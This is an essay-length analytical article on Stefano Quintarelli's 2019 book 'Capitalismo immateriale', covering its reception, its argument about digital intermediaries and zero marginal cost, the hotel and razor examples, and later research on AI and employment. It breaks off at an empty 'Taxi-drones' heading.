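# Stefano Quintarelli's "Capitalismo immateriale" (2019) on digital platforms, AI and the new social conflict

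## The book, its author and its readers

*Capitalismo immateriale: le tecnologie digitali e il nuovo conflitto sociale* ("Immaterial capitalism: digital technologies and the new social conflict") is a book by Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian internet entrepreneur and former member of parliament. The Turin publisher Bollati Boringhieri released it in early 2019. Quintarelli argues that data and software cost almost nothing to copy and move, which lets a handful of firms place themselves between producers and customers in one market after another. These intermediaries control the information that everyone else needs to trade, so they can squeeze hotel and shop owners as well as their workers. He therefore sees the old conflict between capital and labour as now part of a wider one between the intermediaries and everyone who depends on them.

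The most ambitious version of the thesis appears in an unsigned abstract in *Scuola Critica del Digitale* (2020), the programme of a seminar series run by the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, a left-wing research centre in Rome. According to the abstract, inadequate rules have allowed monopoly control of information to prevail over the people who actually produce things. It blames this control for shrinking tax revenue, the steering of political opinion, pressure on workers and traditional businesses, the feeling among many people that they no longer count, and the harsher tone of public debate. This is a lot to attribute to one cause. Tax revenue, for example, also suffers from rules that let multinationals of every kind book their profits abroad.

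### The author

Quintarelli, born in 1965, came to the subject as a businessman. According to the biography in *Costruire il domani* (2016), a press release from Centro Nexa, the Politecnico di Torino's research centre on internet and society, he founded Italy's first student association for computer networking in 1989. Five years later he founded I.NET, the first Italian internet provider for professional customers, which went public and then passed to British Telecom. He was also president of AIIP, the association of Italian internet providers. He later ran the digital division of the group that publishes the financial daily *Il Sole 24 Ore* until July 2012, when he became an independent candidate for the board of the communications regulator.

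An internet provider in the 1990s sold connections to an open network on which many small firms competed, while a newspaper around 2010 had to win readers who increasingly arrived through a search engine or social network that another company owned. The Rome abstract similarly describes today's centralised control of data, and of the processes that collect and use them, as the opposite of the model on which the internet grew up.

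Quintarelli sat in the Chamber of Deputies from 2013 to 2018, where he served on the committee for telecommunications and transport and proposed a bill on device neutrality, the principle that owners of a device may install and remove the software they choose. From 2014 to 2021 he also chaired the steering committee of the Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale, the government's digital agency. The profile *Stefano Quintarelli* on BookWyrm, a site for readers, adds that he belonged to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, convened in 2018. By the time he wrote the book, he had dealt with the internet at a provider, at a publisher and in parliament, which probably explains why the book ends with proposals for legislation.

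### From the first book to the second

Quintarelli developed the book's argument over several years. In 2016 *Il Sole 24 Ore* published his *Costruire il domani. Istruzioni per un futuro immateriale* ("Building tomorrow. Instructions for an immaterial future"), which he presented in Turin that May. Centro Nexa described it as an attempt to imagine the future rather than predict it exactly, with material from publishing, cinema, politics, cryptography, welfare and television. Another publisher, Antonio Tombolini, published an edition in 2017.

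The Brazilian book *Instruções para um futuro imaterial*, published by Elefante in 2019, can be confused with *Capitalismo immateriale*, which appeared the same year and also has "immaterial" in its title. The Brazilian book is almost certainly a translation of Quintarelli's earlier *Costruire il domani*, because its title translates that book's subtitle word for word. Its contents also suggest this. *A mudança do imaterial* (Della Giustina, 2020), a review in a Brazilian education journal, describes a volume made up mostly of Quintarelli's own writings from three decades, with a passage on the five most valuable companies of 2016. The volume's four independent chapters cover basic principles, the effects of digital technology so far, possible futures for fields such as newspapers, health and transport, and proposals for regulation, followed by technical appendices. This description should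 not be taken as an outline of *Capitalismo immateriale*.

However, the earlier book already contains the idea behind the later title. Abramovay and Zanatta, in *Prefácio à edição brasileira*, explain that Quintarelli refuses to call the internet "virtual" because the word suggests something imaginary, as opposed to a real world that one can touch. He speaks instead of an immaterial dimension, the part of economic and social life made of data and software, and insists that it is fully real. Della Giustina gives the example of money in a bank account, which its owner can use to pay bills, shop and make transfers without any banknote having to exist.

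Abramovay and Zanatta note that Quintarelli does not write as an academic, seldom cites other thinkers, and addresses readers who grew up before the internet and find the change hard to follow. Della Giustina recommends the book to lay readers but finds it repetitive, a common fault in collections of this kind. He also doubts some of its sweeping predictions and asks whether countries outside Europe could regulate as Quintarelli wants.

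The conflict between intermediaries and the people who depend on them, which neither the preface nor the review mentions, is the central idea of an essay, "Intermediati digitali, unitevi" ("Digitally intermediated, unite"). The newspaper *Il Foglio* published it on 24 June 2018, a few months after Quintarelli's term in parliament ended. Ten days later, he summed up the idea in English in a message that Farber (2018), in *Re cory Doctorow*, forwarded to the mailing list Interesting People. He wrote that the traditional conflict of capital against labour "has been wrapped in another conflict", that of information against capital and labour together. He also called this second conflict intermediaries against the intermediated.

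The first readers to respond were on the mailing list of the Nexa centre, where Quintarelli is a trustee. In *Quintarelli: "Intermediati digitali, unitevi"*, the centre's co-director, Juan Carlos De Martin, called the essay a further step in ideas Quintarelli had been developing for years. He admired the portrait of the intermediaries and agreed with the remedies, but was not convinced by the pairing of capital with labour. Quintarelli also posted a version of the essay on his blog in July 2018, under a title that extends the appeal to intermediated people worldwide. Another subscriber, Giuseppe Attardi (2019), was still referring the list to that version in February 2019.

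The book followed within weeks. In July 2020 it still had no English translation, which Quintarelli regretted, and its examples had begun to date, since OpenAI had by then released GPT-3, the large language model that preceded ChatGPT. The book's discussion of AI predates the general use of such systems. Quintarelli returned to the book's subject in an article for *Il Sole 24 Ore* in September 2020.

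### What the book covers

The fullest description of the book's contents is in *Il capitalismo immateriale è molto materiale* (Bonini, 2019), a review in the online magazine Doppiozero. Tiziano Bonini reports that the 198-page book covers the relation between capital and labour, finance, cryptocurrencies, journalism, algorithms, self-driving vehicles, the automation of work, political communication, filter bubbles, the singularity and digital monopolies. Filter bubbles are the narrow view of the world that people get when software selects what they see. The singularity is a hypothetical moment when machines improve themselves beyond human control.

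Bonini's page references give some idea of the book's order. It starts with economics, and by page 15 Quintarelli is contrasting the material dimension, where making, storing and moving things costs money, with the immaterial one. The politics comes at the end, in a set of proposals for the European institutions. Shortly before these, on page 178, he gives an example that for Bonini sums up the whole book. In the seventeenth century a pound of pepper cost one pound sterling in Jakarta and sold for a hundred in London, and whoever controlled the sea kept the difference, less the cost of transport. The grower in Java and the cook in London could not reach each other without the ships. Bonini sees Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Uber and Airbnb in the position the East India Company once held.

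The argument relies mostly on four terms from economics and computing. The first is marginal cost, the cost of producing or serving one more unit. Printing and delivering one more copy of a newspaper takes paper, ink and space in the van, while serving one more visitor to its website costs almost nothing. Another is information asymmetry, when one side of a transaction knows much more than the other. For example, the seller of a used car may know that it has been in an accident when the buyer does not.

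Lock-in occurs when users would lose too much by leaving a service. A mother who is tired of a messaging app, for example, keeps it because the other parents in her daughter's class all use it. She could leave if there were interoperability, which lets users of one service exchange messages or data with users of a competing one. Email has always worked this way, so a person with a Google address can write to a person with a Microsoft address. Bonini notes that Quintarelli describes lock-in at length, and he thinks interoperability would probably be effective against digital monopolies.

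### How readers received it

Bonini gives the book qualified approval. He praises its clarity and breadth, and recommends it to anyone who wants to learn the vocabulary of the digital debate. But he says it is not a work of research and has no strong thesis apart from its insistence on the immaterial and the political proposal at the end. He thinks that insistence is the book's greatest weakness, because the digital economy runs on cables, mines and warehouses.

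Bonini does not find the thesis new either. He places it in a line of thought that goes back to the 1960s, when theorists first noticed how much industry had come to depend on knowledge, and runs through Manuel Castells on informational capitalism to the philosopher André Gorz, whose book *L'immateriale* appeared in 2003. Gorz, a post-Marxist, wanted a basic income that would free life from the market, while Quintarelli, whom Bonini calls a liberal, wants more competitive markets. The review ends with two corrections. Ted Nelson, not Douglas Engelbart, invented hypertext, and Quintarelli forgets the compact disc, on sale since 1982, when he remarks that digital music players were rare and awkward before 2001. Both errors are small, though the second suggests that Quintarelli is keen to date the break with the past as late as he can.

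Bonini's complaint that the book lacks a thesis is harder to accept. He hardly discusses the conflict announced in the subtitle, although Quintarelli had already called it the essay's main thesis. He also credits Quintarelli with grasping that the fundamental feature of the period is that the internet first removed the old middlemen and then new ones took their place. A reader may think this claim is wrong or borrowed, but it is a thesis. Bonini is more convincing when he says the book is not research, since a survey that moves from cryptocurrencies to the singularity in under two hundred pages has little room to test its main claim against data.

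In June 2019, subscribers to the Nexa list were discussing *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, in which the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff argues that technology companies depend on recording and predicting behaviour. Quintarelli replied that surveillance was a detail, found in some of the business models of some companies. He saw the real novelty as a new kind of rent, meaning income that comes more from holding a position than from producing anything. He added, with a wink, that somebody ought to write a book about it. A subscriber who signed himself Alberto (2019) answered that there was a good deal more in Zuboff's book than Quintarelli suggested, and that nobody could simply ignore it.

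The warmest praise came from the organisers of a seminar. De Petra (2019), in a message titled *Capitalismo immateriale*, invited the Nexa list to the event with Quintarelli at the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato on 28 May 2019. The invitation describes the book as an original and effective key to the digital transformation of very different industries, one that forcefully raises a political question nobody can avoid. This praise carries less weight than a review because it was meant to attract an audience. The venue is more revealing, since the Centro had devoted its other sessions that spring to the alienation of labour, to the badly paid people who label data and click for a living, and, together with the metalworkers' union Fiom, to the surveillance of employees. Quintarelli's remedies are those of a liberal, yet an audience from the labour movement evidently found some value in his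 diagnosis.

University lawyers took an interest as well. Università di Bologna's flyer *Capitalismo immateriale* (2020), for an online discussion on 14 December 2020, lists Monica Palmirani of the university as chair. The listed discussants were Paolo Coppola, from a department of mathematics and computer science in Udine, and two members of law departments, Mariateresa Maggiolino of Bocconi and Giorgio Spedicato of Bologna. The flyer lists no speaker from an economics department, although the book's case for new rules is based on its economic analysis.

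## How cheap copying and control of data concentrate power

Quintarelli's economic analysis begins with the contrast between the material dimension, where making, storing and moving things costs money, and the immaterial one, where the first copy may be expensive but making, storing and sending further copies costs almost nothing. Favero's Bologna degree thesis, *La produzione di valore tra passato e presente* (2022), examines the same contrast in detail. It lists Quintarelli's book first in its bibliography and shares much of the book's vocabulary, but it does not mark which passages draw on the book, so it is only indirect evidence of what the book says.

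Favero gives the example of a game. Shipping a boxed game from Europe to China takes time and money, while a digital one arrives at once, and each copy after the first costs practically nothing. Material goods are also rival, meaning that one person's use gets in the way of another's, whereas someone who passes on an idea still has it. Returns on material goods usually diminish. Malthus observed in 1798 that farmers cultivate the most fertile land first, then move to land that yields less for the same work. Immaterial goods often bring increasing returns, which the economist Brian Arthur analysed in a 1994 book.

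### Average cost

If a firm spends a fixed amount F before it sells anything and then c on each unit, its average cost per unit for n units is F/n + c. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two firms, each with a fixed cost of 1,000,000 euros. One sells software with a marginal cost of zero, and the other makes an object with a marginal cost of 5 euros.

| Units sold | Average cost if c = 0 | Average cost if c = 5 |
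|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | €100 | €105 |
| 1,000,000 | €1 | €6 |

A software firm with a million customers can charge each of them 2 euros and make a profit of a million euros. A newcomer with 10,000 customers would lose 98 euros on each of them at that price. But the manufacturer has the same advantage over a small rival. In both cases, the small firm's cost per customer is 99 euros higher, because the unit cost c cancels out. The advantage comes from spreading a large fixed cost over many customers, as in steel and aircraft.

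Because its marginal cost is zero, the software firm can take on another million customers without building another factory, so it can grow very fast. It can also give its product away and earn money from advertisers or sellers instead, while the manufacturer loses 5 euros on every unit it gives away. Attardi (2019), in *Intermediati e platform*, used the point about fast growth against Quintarelli's call for the intermediated to unite. He quoted a Harvard Business Review article on how few bottlenecks to growth remain when an extra user costs almost nothing and outside partners or software do most of the work, and he concluded that the intermediated are prisoners of the platforms.

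Cheap copying makes a firm powerful only if the firm also controls something that rivals cannot copy. A newspaper's website has a marginal cost close to zero, yet publishers have lost bargaining power because many other sites can offer a similar article just as cheaply. The money goes to whoever controls the place where readers look for articles. Quintarelli therefore also needs to explain how a firm gets that control.

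### From email to WhatsApp

Goods that anybody can copy are hard to charge for. Favero explains that firms get around this by keeping the good under central control and attaching a contract that says what the user may do with it. These contracts typically forbid users to lend or give away their copy. They now also cover software in physical objects. In 2015 John Deere told the US Copyright Office that farmers who buy its tractors hold only a licence for the software inside.

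Quintarelli discussed the same problem in Juan Carlos De Martin's 2018 thread on the *Il Foglio* essay. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had just said that immaterial goods are not rival and are only partly excludable, so a seller can only partly keep others from using them. Quintarelli saw this as ultimately a justification for central control and the lack of interoperability that comes with it. He disagreed, because encryption can leave data under the user's control wherever the data are stored. Giacomo Tesio, a programmer on the list, replied that he could not follow the reasoning at all. The reasoning is compressed, but the idea is probably that if a company cannot keep others from using a file, it will want to keep the file on its own servers.

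Central control of a service makes it harder for new companies to compete, as the contrast between email and WhatsApp shows. Email runs on shared rules, so any company or university can set up a server that exchanges messages with all the others. Even a new provider with ten customers gives them the same reach as Google does. WhatsApp's founders built a closed service, in which one company runs the servers and people can write only to other users. On a closed rival with ten customers, each person could write to only nine others. Economists use the term "network effect" for the way a service becomes more useful to each user as others join. This effect would put a newcomer at a disadvantage even if it could match the incumbent's costs.

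Quintarelli blames the regulatory choice not to require interoperability, and in the 2018 thread he said that the absence of rules kills the market. Favero, in a passage close to his argument, explains that lawmakers held back from rules in favour of competition because they feared slowing the new industry. They legislated on intellectual property, break-ins to computer systems, editorial liability and the protection of minors, but did nothing for contestability, the real possibility that a competitor wins over a firm's users.

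Regulation is probably only part of the explanation. The owner of a closed service can change it for everyone at once, while a change to email needs the agreement of thousands of independent operators. WhatsApp gave all its users end-to-end encryption in 2016, and most email still lacks it. Open rules have not kept email providers small, since Google and Microsoft run a large share of the world's mailboxes. But a customer who leaves Gmail can still write to everyone who stays. Interoperability, which EU law has since required of WhatsApp, limits what a large firm can do to its users more than it limits the firm's size.

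### Tailored offers

Storing data costs almost nothing, so firms can keep whatever they learn about their users. According to Favero, every platform therefore collects the information it intercepts, in case it turns out to be valuable. Airlines already change fares according to demand and the interest people show in a route. A firm with enough data can tailor its offer to a single person.

This puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose an established online shop has a million customers and can tell from their searches that 10,000 of them are thinking of trying a new competitor. It can offer a discount to those 10,000 and charge everyone else the full price, which costs it 1% of what a general price cut would. The newcomer has no such records, so it has to offer its low price to everybody and guess what they might like. Every sale the established shop makes also adds to its data.

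Firms therefore compete for the whole market. They spend heavily early on to become the service that everybody uses, because little is left to win afterwards. Favero writes that marketing now costs such firms more than technology, and that their most important investment is in getting people to adopt the service and keeping competitors out.

In *Mercati digitali* (2025), the economist Michele Polo describes a similar mechanism, arguing that a leading platform's many users and their data help it grow further and make it hard to dislodge. But he does not expect every digital market to end up with one winner. Several large social networks survive side by side because they can offer different kinds of content and people typically use more than one, which economists call multi-homing. A teenager with both TikTok and Instagram on her phone gives both companies data. Quintarelli's barrier to entry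 should be highest where people have little reason to use a second service.

### The return of the middleman

By this point users are locked in and sellers have to go where the users are, so new middlemen replace the old ones, a process Quintarelli calls re-intermediation. Attardi (2018) quoted the network engineer Richard Bennett making a similar point, that the internet leaves fewer and more powerful middlemen rather than eliminating them. Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist in Rome, suspected that this was less true of services that need adapting to each customer. He asked whether anybody had studied this, and nobody in the exchange pointed to a study.

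Quintarelli uses the term info-plutocracy for the resulting concentration of power in those who control information and computing. Bonini accepts this part of the analysis but sees an old pattern in it. He cites *The Master Switch*, in which the American legal scholar Tim Wu describes a recurring cycle. People take up a new medium for their own social purposes, somebody turns it into a market, and the market closes until another technology opens a new one. If Wu is right, today's intermediaries may not be permanent, but that would do little to help a hotel owner who depends on a booking site now.

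Quintarelli gives the example of pepper that cost one pound in Jakarta and sold for a hundred in London. The pepper was no better in London, so most of the difference paid for the trader's position between the two cities.

The pepper example also weakens Quintarelli's argument. Pepper is bulky, and what one person eats is gone for everyone else. The companies that carried it needed ships, crews and forts. The trade had none of the special properties of the immaterial dimension, yet the intermediary kept nearly all the money. Control of a passage is evidently enough to produce this kind of power, whether or not the goods are material. Software can still make such control quicker to acquire and easier to extend worldwide, and Quintarelli needs only this narrower claim.

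### A new kind of rent

Quintarelli makes a bolder claim in his June 2019 reply about Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. De Martin (2019), in *Joseph Choonara reviews Zuboff "The Age of Surveillance Capitalism"*, had sent the Nexa list Choonara's critical review from a British socialist magazine. Choonara admired Zuboff's evidence but thought she had turned one central feature of capitalism into a whole new economic order. Quintarelli answered that Zuboff and Choonara had both missed the new kind of rent. He wrote that no way of producing rent in history had combined global scale, sunk investments (those a firm cannot recover if it closes) that were minimal compared with revenue, zero variable costs and increasing returns.

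He later said that he should have written "income" instead of "rent". Rent suggests a payment for holding a position, as in the pepper trade, whereas any successful business has an income. The corrected claim is more cautious, but it no longer explains why anyone should object.

The first property, global scale, matters to Quintarelli partly because it lets firms shift profits to countries with low taxes. A reviewer in Doppiozero gives the example of buying a Kindle book and finding a Luxembourg bank account named on his card receipt. He says Amazon had recently come to terms with European tax authorities, so his purchase probably did not add to its offshore profits, but he thinks intangible assets have made tax avoidance much easier in general.

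The claims of small investments and zero variable costs are more doubtful. In Quintarelli's earlier book, Della Giustina found the familiar remark that Uber, the largest taxi company, has no vehicles and Airbnb, the largest accommodation company, has no hotels. But drivers and owners still pay for the cars and rooms. "No variable costs" therefore describes the intermediary's accounts, not the whole service, and part of the intermediary's advantage comes from leaving the material costs to others. Amazon does not fit even this narrower description, because it has warehouses to run. The investment is not always small either, because the money a firm spends to win users is also sunk, since an old advertising campaign cannot be resold.

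### Why "surveillance" is too narrow for him

Current Affairs' *Putting the 'Capitalism' in 'Surveillance Capitalism'* (2021) quotes Zuboff's definition of surveillance capitalism, in which companies treat people's experience as a free raw material and turn it into data about their behaviour. Her account of the conflict broadly resembles Quintarelli's. In a 2018 lecture in Munich (*Il capitalismo della sorveglianza*, 2020), Zuboff contrasted the twentieth century's struggle between industrial capital and labour with a new one between surveillance capitalism and every individual. Quintarelli also puts the owners of ordinary businesses on the losing side, and they suffer less from being watched than from being unable to reach their customers directly.

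Quintarelli has a good case that surveillance only partly explains the power of platforms. Apple lets iPhone users install only software from its own store and, as Favero notes, keeps 30% of the price. Apple could collect that commission without predicting anybody's behaviour. But Quintarelli goes too far when he calls surveillance a detail of some business models. His own explanation of why newcomers stay out relies on tailored offers, and a firm can tailor an offer only if it has recorded what people do.

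Choonara's criticism of Zuboff could also apply to Quintarelli, who names a whole form of capitalism after one of its features. Alberto Cammozzo, who defended Zuboff on the list, was more willing to accept that there was something new, and remarked that quantitative changes had become qualitative ones. Yet Quintarelli had argued in the 2018 thread that monopoly over information is not a problem of capitalism as such. He had debated this over dinner with the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who disagreed. Quintarelli pointed out that such monopolies exist, in different forms, in the United States, China and Russia. He sees the real choice as between central and decentralised control, and thinks either a state or a private company can exercise central control.

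### Bonini's objection

Bonini disputes the argument's starting premise. He points out that digital data are physical marks: magnetic polarities on hard disks, charges on memory cards, microscopic grooves on optical discs. His approach belongs to what media scholars call the material turn, which treats the internet as a set of machines and people in the physical world.

He then goes through Quintarelli's list on page 15. Apple, one of the five leading companies of this supposedly immaterial capitalism, needs raw materials, energy, labour and capital to make an iPhone. Miners in Congo dig coltan, workers in Asian factories assemble the phones, and containers carry them away. Storage has become cheaper, but server farms still need maintenance, and nobody has calculated their environmental impact. Information travels through cables and satellites as oil does through pipelines, and the undersea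 cables are as physical as the telegraph cables of the 1850s. Amazon also has shift work, which Quintarelli assigns to the material dimension.

Bonini writes that downloading or streaming an album takes two and a half times as much energy as buying the vinyl record in a shop. The comparison must depend on how often people play the album and how they travel to the shop, and he specifies neither.

Bonini's other objection is historical. André Gorz traced the use of knowledge as capital back to about 1880, when Carl Duisberg organised chemical research at Bayer on industrial lines. Gorz was interested in the value that human creativity adds to goods, above all through brands, and he did not tie it to computers. Commercial radio and television also sold something intangible, the attention of their audiences, as cheap newspapers had done since the 1830s. Bonini concludes that immateriality cannot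 be what sets the digital economy apart. He also thinks the word does harm, because people who imagine an industry as weightless will not ask how it affects the environment and workers.

Quintarelli acknowledges the hardware and holds that the material and immaterial dimensions supplement each other. Abramovay and Zanatta report that in the earlier book he rejects the image of a "cloud" and the word "virtual", and treats the immaterial dimension as determining how people use materials, energy and living resources. A navigation app, for instance, changes where drivers burn petrol.

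Much of the disagreement is thus about wording. An undersea cable costs about the same to lay whether it carries a thousand messages or a billion, so its cost is already covered by F in the formula. Bonini's claim that Apple belongs to the material dimension as much as Exxon does is also only partly true, because Apple can sell the same app a million times, while Exxon can sell a barrel of oil only once.

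The historical objection is more serious. Long before the internet, a television station could serve one more viewer at no extra cost, so zero marginal cost is not new. But the station sent everyone the same advertisement and rarely reached beyond its own country. Worldwide reach and offers tailored to individuals are newer, and Quintarelli's case is stronger when he relies on these rather than on cheap copying.

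### AI and the cost of an answer

"No variable costs" is hard to apply to large AI models, which came into general use after Quintarelli wrote the book. A model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, but every answer takes processor time and electricity. Each chip has limited capacity to share among requests, so computing power is a rival good. This is why developers usually charge business customers by the amount of text that the model processes and generates. Sunk investment is not minimal either, since training a leading model takes a data centre full of specialised chips.

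Markets still tend towards concentration despite these costs. If the manufacturer in the earlier illustration had a fixed cost of 100 million euros and the same marginal cost of 5 euros, its average cost would be 10,005 euros at 10,000 units and 105 euros at a million. The gap between a small and a large producer would grow from 99 euros per unit to 9,900. The large firm could no longer serve people for free, but its small rival would be at a far greater disadvantage than before. Some developers reduce this disadvantage by publishing models that others can download and run, so newcomers avoid the cost of training but still pay for the computing needed to answer users.

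AI therefore fits Quintarelli's conclusion better than his premises. It also complicates his opposition between information and capital, because a firm that wants to control this kind of information must first raise an enormous amount of capital.

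## The new conflict, and what AI does to work

Nineteenth-century socialists described a conflict between factory owners, who wanted long hours and low wages, and workers, who wanted the opposite. Quintarelli thinks this conflict continues inside a larger one, which sets the firms that control information against both owners and workers. In the message that Farber forwarded, he called this larger conflict "information vs. capital&labor". On this view, a hotel owner and the cleaners can still argue about pay while a booking site reduces the money they are arguing over.

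"Information" here means intermediaries such as Booking and Amazon, and "capital" means the owners of ordinary businesses that need these intermediaries to reach customers. This is an unusually narrow use of "capital", since Booking and Amazon have shareholders too. Bonini points out that many of the old capitalists now sit on the boards of the new digital companies, and he warns against implying that the earlier ones were better. A pension fund may also own shares in both Booking and a hotel chain. The claim therefore makes more sense as a description of positions in a market than of two separate groups of people.

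### A room for 100 euros

In 2018, Juan Carlos De Martin told the Nexa list that the pairing of capital with labour did not convince him. Quintarelli replied with an example from the hotel trade. Booking takes about 20% of a room's price including VAT, which he counts as about 24% of the price without it, so a hotelier who sells a room for 100 before VAT receives 76. Hotels paid middlemen before, but those middlemen competed with one another and took much less. The hotelier now tries to save on everything, from maintenance to staff.

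Quintarelli gave no source for his figures, and the VAT step depends on assumptions. If a room costs 100 euros before tax, the VAT rate is v and the site charges a share c of the price including VAT, the commission is 100 × c × (1 + v) euros. With c at 20% and Italy's standard VAT rate of 22%, this is 24.40 euros. But hotel stays in Italy are taxed at a reduced rate of 10%, which lowers the commission to 22 euros and leaves the hotelier 78. The commission rate matters more than the VAT rate, since with c at 15% and VAT still at 10%, the hotelier would keep 83.50 euros.

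Even so, a fee of this size can take most of a hotel's profit. Suppose a room sells for 100 euros a night, and wages, maintenance and other costs come to 70. The hotelier makes 30 euros on a guest who books directly and, on Quintarelli's figures, 6 euros on one who comes through Booking. Booking takes 24% of the price but 80% of the profit, which gives the owner a reason to look for savings on staff.

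The calculation changes if the room would otherwise stay empty. The hotel has to pay most of the 70 euros anyway, and if cleaning and laundry cost 15, a Booking guest leaves it 61 euros better off. Quintarelli accepts that some businesses currently gain because they sell more, but he says they know how dependent they are. One entrepreneur told Quintarelli that these intermediaries have the power of life and death over firms, after his own had cut him off for about a week over an administrative mix-up.

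Booking's commission is close to a toll when the guest would have found the hotel anyway, and otherwise it pays for a service. A lot therefore depends on how many guests fall into each group, which Quintarelli did not estimate.

### A razor for 53 euros

His other example was a razor that he found for 53 euros both on Amazon and on the website of Unieuro, an Italian electronics chain. He went to buy it at a Unieuro shop near his home, but the price there was 72 euros, so he went home and ordered it from Amazon. The manager of a large electronics retailer had told a friend of his that many people still visited but sales were well down, because customers used the shop as a showroom. Such a retailer first cuts running costs and stock, then staff, so Amazon's prices put pressure on both capital and labour.

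The razor is a weaker example than the hotel room. Amazon competes with Unieuro for the sale rather than taking a share of it, and the customer saves 19 euros. Shopkeepers and their assistants also lost out together when supermarkets replaced small grocers, even though nobody controlled information. Marco Fioretti, another subscriber, replied that he had once tried to avoid Amazon by ordering from a different retailer's website. After several unavailable offers, he gave up on the 34th click, by his count, and bought from Amazon. So at least part of Amazon's advantage is that it runs a better shop. Quintarelli's argument applies more directly to the independent merchants who sell on Amazon's site and pay it a commission.

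### The call to unite

The *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 ends by calling on the workers of all countries to unite. Quintarelli adapted the appeal for the titles of his *Il Foglio* essay and its blog version, replacing the workers with the intermediated, meaning the businesses, workers and users who can reach each other only through an intermediary. His version therefore includes many of the owners against whom Marx and Engels wanted workers to organise. The appeal is partly a joke, since his remedies aim to increase competition while keeping private ownership.

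Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister and an economist far to Quintarelli's left, later made a similar appeal in his book *Tecnofeudalesimo*. *Corriere della Sera*'s cultural supplement, *la Lettura*, quotes his call for serfs, proletarians and "vassals of the cloud" to unite. The vassals are business owners who depend on platforms to reach their customers, so his appeal would also ally workers with some owners.

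Marx and Engels also explained that workers would be able to unite because factories brought them together in large numbers. The intermediated have no such meeting place. Two hotels in the same town are rivals, and one that leaves Booking loses guests to its neighbour. Attardi, who had called the intermediated prisoners of the platforms, suggested that local groups of providers join a worldwide federation and share the earnings that now go to the owner of one central platform. Luigi Scorca, another subscriber, found the idea interesting but hard to carry out. Fioretti thought it could not work until individuals had personal clouds, meaning online storage and services under their own domain names that they could move between hosts. Quintarelli did not take part in the exchange.

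Attardi's objection is strongest against any plan that requires businesses to leave a platform. Businesses can also act together while they stay. In 2025 more than 10,000 European hotels joined a damages claim against Booking over clauses that had stopped them from offering lower prices elsewhere, and they did not have to give up their listings to do so. But this was an alliance of owners, and such a claim does not oblige a hotel to share any damages with its staff.

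### Labour's doubtful ally

Vincenzo Giorgino, of the University of Turin, raised this problem in the 2018 thread. He understood the complaints of consumers and traditional shops, but could not see what was progressive about an alliance between labour and capital when capital would replace workers with machines as soon as it could. A hotelier who no longer had to pay the commission might spend the money on self-service check-in.

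Giorgino did not want to defend existing jobs either. He expected work in shops, warehouses and factories to shrink even in an economy based on sharing, because people who share cars need fewer of them. He hoped people would voluntarily pool their data in systems that neither the state nor the market controlled. Giacomo Tesio, the programmer who had questioned Quintarelli's reasoning on encryption, reminded Giorgino that wine and bread still take labour and capital to produce.

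Quintarelli did not answer Giorgino in the thread. About three hours after Giorgino's message, he did answer Tesio, who had argued that technology now pushes down wages and takes away jobs. Quintarelli agreed and said this was all the more reason to intervene, though people would then disagree about how. So he was not assuming that automation is harmless to workers, but he still had not explained why workers should trust their employers.

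The alliance between owner and cleaner is easier to defend if its aims are limited. Both would benefit from a rule that lowered commissions, and they could support it together while disagreeing about everything else. How they divided the gain would depend on the older conflict, which Quintarelli's scheme leaves in place.

Bonini thinks that older conflict decides how well workers are protected. He notes that even the first factory workers had no regular shifts or holidays. He blames a lack of social conflict, not the technology, for jobs in the gig economy and digital journalism having fewer rules today. He also says the balance between capital and labour changed long before the platforms, and mentions the 1980 march of the forty thousand in Turin, when Fiat managers and office staff demonstrated against a strike.

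In the hotel example, then, a higher commission does not automatically lower wages. A strong union contract could force the owner to accept a smaller profit or close. But Bonini probably separates technology from conflict too sharply. Couriers who receive orders one by one through an app have fewer chances to meet than workers on an assembly line, which makes a strike harder to organise.

### Automation and jobs

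Bonini lists algorithms, self-driving vehicles, automation and the singularity among the topics of *Capitalismo immateriale*, but does not say what Quintarelli argues about them. In the preface to the Brazilian edition of Quintarelli's earlier book, *Costruire il domani*, Abramovay and Zanatta report that he did not believe in the massive destruction of jobs that many authors predicted, or in completely autonomous cars. He may have revised these views before the 2019 book. They also report that he saw a gulf between people who do creative, very well-paid work on the internet and the many who merely use digital devices. He seems to have worried more about inequality than about unemployment.

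Research from 2025 broadly supports the expectation about jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours. But Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, using American payroll data, found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A decline among beginners can go unnoticed in national figures for years, because firms can stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

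Italian researchers have since studied the question task by task, including Passerini and Seghezzi (2026) in *IA, lavoro e trasformazione sociale* and Sacchi, Buzzelli and colleagues (2026) in a report for the technology industry association Anitec-Assinform. A hotel receptionist, for example, answers messages, checks in guests and deals with complaints. If messages take up a third of the day and AI halves that time, the hotel saves a sixth of the working time, and five receptionists can do what six did. The occupation survives, but one receptionist in six may lose their job unless the hotel finds more for its staff to do.

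It can also be hard to tell whether AI caused a particular job loss. In *From the Internet of social networks to the Internet of personal AI agents* (2026), Rondina, Vetrò, De Martin and colleagues list AI as a "justification" for massive layoffs (the quotation marks are theirs). They also cite a 2025 MIT report that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which produces text and images. Companies that gain nothing from a technology have probably not replaced many people with it. But the figure describes early projects, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

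Quintarelli was still sceptical in late 2025, when he wrote the preface to Jacopo Paoletti's *Economia, impresa e umano nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025). He cited Wharton management professor Peter Cappelli's observation that adopting generative AI, managing it and correcting its mistakes may take more resources than it saves. Quintarelli wrote that large companies can absorb these costs, but the small firms that make up most of the Italian economy cannot do so alone. He placed his hopes in what he called "boring AI", which reduces waste and improves logistics, quality and safety.

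His concern for small firms is consistent with the earlier essay, but he does not discuss what boring AI would do to their employees. Software that plans better delivery routes may let a company make the same deliveries with fewer drivers. The cost of correcting mistakes falls as models improve, so it gives workers little lasting protection. As Quintarelli expected, there has been no mass job destruction so far, but data from 2025 cannot settle what systems as capable as those of late 2026 will do.

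### Taxi-drones

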